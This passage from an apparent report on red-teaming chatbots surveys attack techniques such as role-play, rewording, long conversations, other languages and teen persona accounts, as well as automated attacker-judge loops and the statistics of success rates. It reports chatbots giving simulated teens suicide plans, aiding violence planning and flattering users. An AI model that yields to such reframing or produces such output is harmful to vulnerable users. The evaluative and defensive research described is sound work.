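The simplest technique is to ask outright. A direct request shows how the product responds to someone who makes no effort to get around its guardrails, and a tester can send the same request to many products and compare the answers. In the Singapore test, 86 percent of the answers accepted as biased, more than 1,100 in all, came after a single prompt. The scoring rules probably raised that share, since testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points for two prompts and one point for three.

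Role-play and rewording help when a direct request fails. The tester puts the request inside a story, gives it an innocent purpose, or replaces the words most likely to trigger a filter. If the product then supplies what it had refused, the guardrail was responding to the wording more than to the harm. IMDA found that even positive questions worked well, such as which Chinese city was richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people. The South Korean team also succeeded with creative tasks, such as casting a character. Some developers may regard these as harmless questions with silly answers, so testers need to decide in advance whether such answers count as failures.

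Testers use long conversations to find failures that build up gradually, such as a chatbot encouraging dependence or sliding into a role it declined at the start. The model processes the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a request that looks alarming on its own may look like a natural next step after an hour of related talk. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss this buildup. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a conversation in which ChatGPT produced a suicide plan for a simulated 13-year-old within 65 minutes and suicide notes within 72. Long conversations are slow, though, and hard to repeat, because two runs that begin identically soon diverge.

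Testing in other languages shows whether guardrails that work in English also work in those languages. In Singapore's exercise, annotators accepted 927 of the 1,380 answers flagged in regional languages (67 percent), but only 408 of the 829 flagged in English (49 percent). IMDA takes this as a sign that guardrails are weaker outside English. It may well be right, but these percentages cover only the answers that testers chose to flag, so they do not show how often the models failed. IMDA also notes that the testers' language skills influenced the result. In addition, IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the regional ones. A fair comparison would use the same prompts in each language and, as far as possible, the same graders.

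Images and voice give testers more ways to present a request. A filter designed for typed text may miss the same words in a photograph or recording, and a model may have had less safety training on pictures and speech than on text. When a product generates pictures or video, testers also have to examine the output itself, since harmless words can produce a harmful image, as when the DALL-E testers used innocent-sounding prompts to get explicit pictures. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, and found Sora 2's protections much weaker, even on teen accounts. Sora 2 also made it easy to create realistic fake videos, a risk that a test of written answers would not reveal.

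Test accounts let adults see how a product responds to a teenager or a person in crisis. Testers can cover many models quickly by telling each one through its API that the user is 13. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, covered 32 models from nine companies and 25 categories of risk, and on average a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios (Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*). But testing the model alone misses parental alerts, age prediction and teen settings, so Common Sense Media's staff build accounts with a specific age and hold the conversations themselves (*Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*). This takes much longer, and an adult tester still can't reproduce a teenager's everyday use of the product. The tester also risks an account ban if the company's terms forbid false ages.

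### From human crowds to automated attackers

Large-scale red-teaming of language models dates from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had people attack models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They tested four types of model at each size: a plain language model; one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that generated several answers and kept the least harmful; and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew. Size made no clear difference for the other types.

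Ganguli and colleagues also released all 38,961 attacks, along with the instructions they gave the testers. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler, nonviolent unethical advice. Other researchers can use a dataset like this to study which approaches people think of, and developers can use it as a source of training examples. However, it includes only the attacks that participants had the imagination and patience to try.

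In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write the attacks. The attacking model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of the replies as offensive. Changing the attacking model's instructions also revealed groups of people that the chatbot insulted, private training data that it repeated, and real phone numbers that it gave out as its own.

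In its simplest form, the attacker just writes many questions and the researchers keep those that work. Perez and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries to maximize

r − βD

where r is the classifier's score for how offensive the chatbot's reply was, D measures how far the attacker's writing has moved from that of the original language model, and β sets how heavily this movement counts against it. If β is too low, the attacker may find one strange question that works and repeat it endlessly, which produces an impressive success rate and very little information. If β is too high, it stays close to ordinary questions and misses rarer faults. The classifier also limits what the attacker can learn, because harm that the classifier fails to recognize earns no reward.

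Many current systems keep these three parts (an attacker, a target and an automated judge) and run them in a loop. The attacker sends a prompt, the judge scores the target's answer, and the attacker uses the score and the answer to write its next prompt. Like a human tester, the attacker can drop an approach that fails and develop one that partly works, but it can do this thousands of times in a row.

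*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats drawing out harmful outputs as a search with a limited number of queries. A model can pass a fixed set of questions and still fail when the framing changes slightly or the conversation continues, while human experts are expensive and their work is hard to repeat for every new version. The search has a diversity requirement, which discourages the attacker from submitting many variants of one prompt, and a coverage requirement, which makes it look in every category of harm. Fixing the number of queries lets testers compare attackers.

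Attackers can draw out more harmful outputs by adapting their strategy to a model's earlier answers. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), which tested models on harmful financial requests, the attacker did this for up to five rounds with each target. For nearly all the models, the attack success rate rose steadily from the second round to the fifth. Some increase is unsurprising because more tries give an attacker more chances to succeed, but the answers also became more severe, especially in models that had looked fairly robust in the early rounds. A test that stopped after one message would have overestimated those models' robustness.

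Automated attackers are most useful once someone has named the harm and written a criterion a machine can apply. They can then repeat the search after every product update. They are less likely to reveal that a harmless-sounding phrase is an insult in Thai, or that a reply would frighten a teenager, unless the judge already has that knowledge. IMDA is looking for ways to automate its tests because human testing and grading take so many resources, and it plans to build benchmarks from the answers its human experts found.

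### Public exercises

Writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described the August 2023 exercise at DEF CON as the first public assessment of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes. The tasks included getting a chatbot to spread political misinformation, show demographic bias or claim to be sentient.

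OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organizers' 2024 report on the results. Participants found it fairly hard to get the chatbots to break their own rules but easy to get them to make false statements, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*. The format may have contributed, since anyone who attempted all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to draw out a false statement but not to gradually persuade a chatbot to break its rules. The 2024 event at DEF CON moved away from one-off prompts and tried to simulate a realistic evaluation of a language model, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

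In November 2024, Singapore's IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which had also helped organize the DEF CON event, used a small group of experts instead of a large crowd of testers. The 54 specialists, from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and two other models under code names, so that opinions about the companies would not affect the results. One tester asked a model for a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A grader without local knowledge could easily have missed the ethnic stereotypes in that answer.

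Another 308 people took part online that December. They flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them. At the in-person event, gender bias accounted for 26 percent of accepted answers, the largest share. IMDA published its instructions for testers and annotators, its scoring rules and many examples so that other countries can run the same test. In the follow-up, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks instead of stereotypes.

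NIST piloted a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in the fall of 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or older could join the online red-teaming, and that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions, and a travel assistant invent facts. These failures stood in for more serious ones. The spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and the meal planner represented risks of personalization such as harmful bias.

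Testers can try to make an application reveal a harmless secret, such as the ending of a television series, instead of dangerous content. This substitution lets members of the public practice attacks without producing anything dangerous, but it makes the results harder to apply to real harms. Developers train their models to withhold instructions for violence but probably not television spoilers, so a spoiler test mainly shows how well an application follows the instructions of the company that built it.

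NIST published its results in November 2025 in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organizations had submitted seven applications. The report includes the red-teamers' instructions, the questionnaires and counts of the graders' decisions across 508 conversations, but NIST labels the products in its example scores only as Applications A, B and C. Their red-teaming scores were 2.88, 3.55 and 3.39 on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. NIST warns that readers cannot meaningfully compare these scores, because each application had a different task. The report can therefore help someone design a test but not choose a chatbot.

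For a second exercise, at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, the organizers picked red-teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked office software and other AI products that four companies had volunteered, including a system that generates video from text. They covered six categories of risk and also assessed whether NIST's guidance on generative AI was useful for red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues describe this design but give no results, and they call the government body involved "an undisclosed U.S. government partner."

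A full report existed, but the government never released it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and its parent agency, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, so the explanation rests on these sources. One of them, a former NIST employee, said releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of red-teaming and directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

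NIST has continued to work with public competitions, though on security. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation joined the company Gray Swan in a large contest to attack AI agents, which NIST describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

### Outside investigations and what companies did

Outside investigators choose their own targets, and since 2025 many of them have chosen consumer chatbots that teenagers use.

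For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (August 2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, each focused on a different topic: mental health, eating disorders or substance abuse. They worked from a list of 20 prompts and recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours. They then repeated their questions on a larger scale and classed 638 of 1,200 responses (53 percent) as harmful. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behavior before giving detailed, personalized plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025)). A grader who counted any warning as a pass would have reported a much lower figure.

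OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes and handles sensitive situations. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, though the investigation may not have prompted them. CCDH then repeated its test on GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, sending 120 prompts to each, which allowed a direct check of OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and was more likely to keep the risky conversation going.

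OpenAI added automatic age prediction in January 2026, and ChatGPT for Teens brought new parental notifications about eating disorders that August. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the test of that mode described earlier, reports that ChatGPT fell below the 95 percent threshold on three of the five Red Lines. The group asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it improves. OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed under-18 users seeing more hotline information over the same period, as Fried reported. Both findings could be true, because the testers chose prompts that called for help and OpenAI looked at many more conversations, though outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figure.

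The parental alerts fired twice across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Common Sense Media received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and suggests that the system reacts more to accumulated history than to the seriousness of what a teenager writes. But those accounts had also had weeks to finish linking, so the alerts fit OpenAI's explanation about unfinished links equally well. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking an account, leaving it unused for several days, and only then starting a conversation about a crisis.

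CCDH tested ChatGPT again for its November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers, again posing as children, classed 41 percent of responses as harmful, and simple techniques for getting around the guardrails raised this to 82 percent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. The 41 percent is lower than the 53 percent from 2025, but it would show progress only if the prompts and grading had stayed the same. The jump to 82 percent is more informative about the guardrails, since a child who is refused may well rephrase the request.

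Testing several products at once can show whether a failure is avoidable. In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight of the ten typically assisted. Overall, responses offered usable help about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence about 12 percent of the time, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*. Anthropic's Claude consistently recognized the growing danger and tried to dissuade the user. Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the time but did not reliably discourage the user, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

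The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found a similar spread. Of its 420 multi-step attacks in English and French, about 2 percent succeeded against Anthropic's model and 62 percent against Google's Gemini. The most permissive consumer product failed about two-thirds of the time. An app inherits the baseline safety of the model it is built on, so a homework helper built on a weak model starts with that model's faults. The audit excluded child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, so it did not test protections against one of the gravest harms.

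CNN sent its findings to all ten companies, and several said they had improved safety since the tests, Mashable reported. Those claims are hard to evaluate until someone repeats the tests. The clearest change came from Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In September 2025, youth safety experts declared it unsafe for teenagers after accounts registered to minors encountered hundreds of instances of grooming and sexual exploitation. By October, the company had announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, a restriction that anyone can check with a single account.

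State governments have begun to use this work in court. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. Oregon and Virginia also sued over sexualized images of children created by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. According to Newsroom America, CCDH says that its *Fake friend* research is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI and that Virginia is using its research against Musk's companies.

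## How far can the results be trusted?

A red-team finding shows that a failure is possible. For example, a recording of ChatGPT writing a suicide plan for an account posing as a 13-year-old proves that the chatbot can do this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of result an "existence proof," and it needs no statistics. They object instead to the attack success rates that researchers often publish alongside such findings and use to rank chatbots by safety.

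One failure is weak evidence of how often users encounter it, because testers, unlike most users, try to provoke failures. A test without failures also does not show that a system is safe. The reliability of either result depends on the number of attempts, the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the grading.

### Counting attempts

A reported attack success rate depends on how many times testers try each prompt. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt 1 percent of the time. If a tester sends that prompt 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 392 attempts, it is about 98 percent. If every prompt in a test behaved this way, a tester who tried each one once would report a success rate of about 1 percent, while a tester who tried each one up to 392 times and counted any harmful answer as a success would report about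 98 percent for the same chatbot.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2. The researchers who ran it reported success rates of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for an established rival. But they generated 392 answers per prompt with their own method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the rival. In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the model's randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge.

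Retrying matters less when the failures are concentrated in a few prompts. An average failure rate of 1 percent could mean that every prompt fails one time in 100, or that one prompt in 100 fails every time. Trying each prompt 100 times would produce at least one failure on 63 percent of prompts in the first case, but still only 1 percent in the second. Testers can show readers which case applies by publishing results for each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single attempt puts 7.6 percent of prompts in the wrong category.

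The right number of attempts depends on whom the tester is imitating. A single attempt is a fair model of a teenager who asks once and gives up, but someone determined to get instructions for a weapon can keep regenerating the response for hours.

### When nothing goes wrong

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and sees no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, 300 attempts would produce no failures only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent of the time, and at higher rates this would be rarer still. For n attempts with no failures, the upper bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, where seeing no failures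 gives a bound of 0.57 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

An upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate still allows a great deal of harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times per billion, and a test of 300 prompts would almost certainly miss it. The same study tries to forecast such failures from small samples. When it used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts with that margin of error are useful for planning but too rough for certification.

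The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often are not. Many test sets consist of a few templates with the details changed, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 300 prompts came from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The test would then be equivalent to about 88 independent attempts, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 3.4 percent. A conversation in which the tester adapts to each reply counts as one attempt, however many messages it contains.

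Even a correct bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

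Kaur nevertheless argues that critics dismiss clean results too quickly. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent as with a rate of 1 percent, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it hardly helps distinguish between those rates. Existing benchmarks can therefore provide some evidence about common harms but very little about rare catastrophic ones.

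To learn how often users encounter harmful output, a company would have to grade a random sample of its real conversations. The grading would need to be very accurate, because when harm is rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the true cases.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that 2 percent of a chatbot's outputs are truly harmful. An automated judge catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

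| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The tester would report a harmful-output rate of 6.8 percent, more than three times the true rate, and only 19 of the 68 flags (28 percent) would be right. The judge grades 95 percent of outputs correctly, but there are 49 times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more wrong flags than right ones.

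If s is the share of harmful outputs the judge catches, f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags and α the true rate, then on average

reported rate = sα + f(1 − α)

A tester who knows s and f can solve this for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which in this notation is (reported rate − f)/(s − f). Here it gives (0.068 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02, the 2 percent we started with. In practice the tester has to estimate s and f from a sample that people have graded, and small errors in those estimates can change the conclusion. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 6.8 percent instead of 5, a chatbot with no harmful outputs would produce the same reported rate.

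Judges do much worse on jailbreaks than this example assumes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four commonly used judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Best-of-N tries many slightly scrambled versions of a request and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful, so each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, as well as giving the model another chance to produce a harmful one. However, the study labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would grade correctly, so the near-chance accuracy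 applies to hard cases rather than to everything a chatbot writes.

### Why two success rates are seldom comparable

Sometimes the prompts are not harmful. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80 percent in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow OpenAI's rules.

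Definitions of success also vary. Human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Someone worried about real-world damage might count only instructions that work, and would get a lower success rate from the same answers.

Using the same judge for two chatbots does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each one's outputs. The judge tends to miss harm in the first system and raise false alarms about the second, so it reports failure rates of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. This problem occurred in an earlier jailbreak study, where the judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude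 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. The Media Ecosystem Observatory used the same set of attacks on Anthropic's model and Gemini, and differences in judging are unlikely to explain the gap of about 60 points between them. Comparing either rate with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures for ChatGPT would mean very little. Small differences are hard to detect even when the attacks and judging are the same. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

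### When people disagree about harm

All of this assumes that human graders know the right answer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts and how bad it is, from "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, where they largely agree. Of the 104 research papers it reviewed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Most of this research therefore measures risks that reasonable graders may score differently.

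*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human graders can disagree. The researchers had another model play users with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations with ChatGPT. Two research assistants then graded every reply for eight behaviors, including flattery, reinforcing delusions and referring the user to help. The correlation between their scores was only 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for overall positive and negative behavior, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main findings held whichever grader's scores the researchers used, so disagreement about single replies need not invalidate a study, but it does make a difference of a few points between two chatbots hard to trust.

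A tester can reduce disagreement by writing a stricter rubric, but the tester's own choice then settles the contested question. If the tester publishes the rubric, the level of agreement and some of the disputed answers, readers can at least see what the score depends on.

### Repeating a test on a changing product

Outsiders normally check a surprising result by repeating the experiment, but a commercial chatbot may have changed by the time they test it. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed.

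*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer models through an API. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety evaluations. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A tester who records only that name cannot tell later which model gave the answers.

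Recording the exact model version helps, but companies can change filters, system prompts and the rules for routing requests without changing the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this "version drift," as opposed to "product drift," in which the company replaces or removes the model itself. Outsiders can sometimes detect changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token (a word or piece of a word) and track the probabilities that the model assigns to it. Their method can detect a single step of additional training, but testers can't use it to determine whether the model has become safer, and it works only where the API reveals these probabilities.

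The API and the consumer app can also behave differently on the same day. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts within seconds of each other through the APIs and web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). The API versions scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher across nine benchmarks. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9 percent). On a test of sycophancy, or siding with whatever the user says, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28 points. Neither adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts nor changing the API's settings closed the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API were running the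 same model, which may account for some of the difference.

Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behavior from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API. Because the difference changed direction between models, testers cannot estimate the app's behavior by adjusting API results by a fixed amount. They need to test the app itself to support a claim about what ChatGPT users see. Large automated studies through the API are better evidence about the model that other companies build into their own products.

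### Is it security theater?

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2024 that offering red-teaming as the answer to every concern about AI comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. They looked at six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three led to public examples of the findings. Testers short of time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, leaving harder ones unexamined. The companies often did not explain what they had fixed, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked.

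Research papers had little more effect. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses were muted and that the reported flaws mostly persisted. In one exception, OpenAI responded to an attack that made ChatGPT repeat its training data. It made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they had reported the flaw.

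The critique is a convincing argument against treating red-teaming as proof that a system is safe, and the zero-failure arithmetic supports it. It is a weaker argument against red-teaming itself. Six exercises chosen from public reports cannot show what companies fixed privately, and a company can respond sensibly to a finding without canceling a release, as OpenAI did when it strengthened DALL-E's defenses. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that in every case red-teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their critique would be much weaker if developers fixed the problems testers found and then let someone check the fixes.

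*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains away newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Its red team tests this repair process along with the guardrails. With such a process in place, it is more useful to ask how much harm an attacker can do before a jailbreak is fixed than whether any jailbreak exists, since one nearly always does.

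The evidence that real fixes last is mixed. The largest count covers security flaws in AI applications. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) found that developers had begun to fix 1,089 of 1,359 reported vulnerabilities, or 80 percent, a much better response than Feffer and colleagues saw. But 59 percent of the fixes the researchers checked left open at least one of the routes in the original report. Harmful outputs are probably harder to fix than these flaws, because the same request can take many forms. Attackers also change which prompts they use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing site to reconstruct which prompts were popular during 2023, and found that the dominant ones changed over the year. A filter built to stop the prompts popular in January could therefore do very well in a retest but stop few of the attacks in use by December.

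The best evidence on harmful outputs comes from repeated tests of the same product. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much bad behavior from ChatGPT-5 as from ChatGPT-4o, though the newer model still flattered users and rarely pushed back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, testing different harms, had found GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o. Both results could be right, since training that makes a model less likely to endorse a delusion may not stop it from giving advice on extreme dieting. Neither study can show that red-teaming caused the changes it measured, because OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and news coverage about the same behavior.

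Developers can clearly reduce specific harms, and they sometimes do so in response to outside findings. There is much less evidence that the reductions survive rewording, new attacks and the next update. To find out, testers would have to retest the same products repeatedly, with both old and new prompts, without losing their accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful prompts so often got accounts suspended.

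## What do company terms forbid, and how are they enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use their terms of service to ban attempts to get around their guardrails. Testers who make such attempts risk losing the accounts they need to retest a product over months.

### What the terms forbid

ChatGPT users agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on November 20. Claude users agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, and its *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates the current version of that policy to November 12, 2026, in its *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Gemini is covered by Google's general terms and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on December 17, 2024. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms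 of Service* quotes the clause on jailbreaking in the general terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing guardrails** | Bans it, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans it, including jailbreaking | Bans it, including "adversarial prompting" |
| **Exceptions** | Case by case, for approved partners | With prior authorization | Within Google's own safety and bug testing programs |
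| **Automated queries** | Bans them in the consumer product but sells API access | Bans them in the consumer product but sells API access | Bans them where a web page's machine-readable instructions forbid them |
| **Accounts** | Requires accurate registration details | Requires accurate details and bans using several accounts to get around guardrails | Bans fake accounts and hiding one's identity in order to break the terms |

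OpenAI does not define the "unsolicited safety testing" it bans. Nothing about such testing appears in the change log for the November 2026 version, so the ban is probably older. In the same policy, OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking," but only within its rules on training rival models. This may mean only that ordinary benchmarking doesn't count as copying the model, and it does not clearly override the ban on safety testing.

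A paired test that sends invented résumés through an API probably breaks none of these rules, unless OpenAI regards bias as a safety matter. The prompts are harmless and nobody bypasses a guardrail. The test can also be automated, because OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover API customers, forbid data extraction only when it uses methods the API does not permit.

Tests for harmful output break the rules more easily. Anthropic bans promoting or facilitating self-harm and gives "soliciting methods" as an example, so a tester can breach the policy by asking a question even if Claude refuses to answer it. Anthropic invites users to report biased or harmful answers they come across, but people may need permission to look for them deliberately.

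Persona tests can also require false registration details. The Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, which appears to conflict with OpenAI's rule that registration details be accurate. But an adult who registers truthfully may never see the protections for teenagers.

Testers who follow the rules on automation cannot collect a large sample of what ordinary users see. Using a script to send thousands of prompts to the ChatGPT or Claude app breaches the consumer terms, so testers can collect only a small sample from the app by hand. They can use the same script to collect a large sample through the API, but Wang et al. and Kirgis et al. found that the API and the app can behave quite differently.

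### Who can get permission

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies for seven leading systems, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of most of these companies barred the research needed to find jailbreaks and similar flaws. Some companies promised not to pursue security researchers, but those promises mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

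Cohere and OpenAI made partial exceptions. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks through its API if the tester reported any output that violated its policy. OpenAI extended its legal promise to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. They also asked OpenAI about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply.

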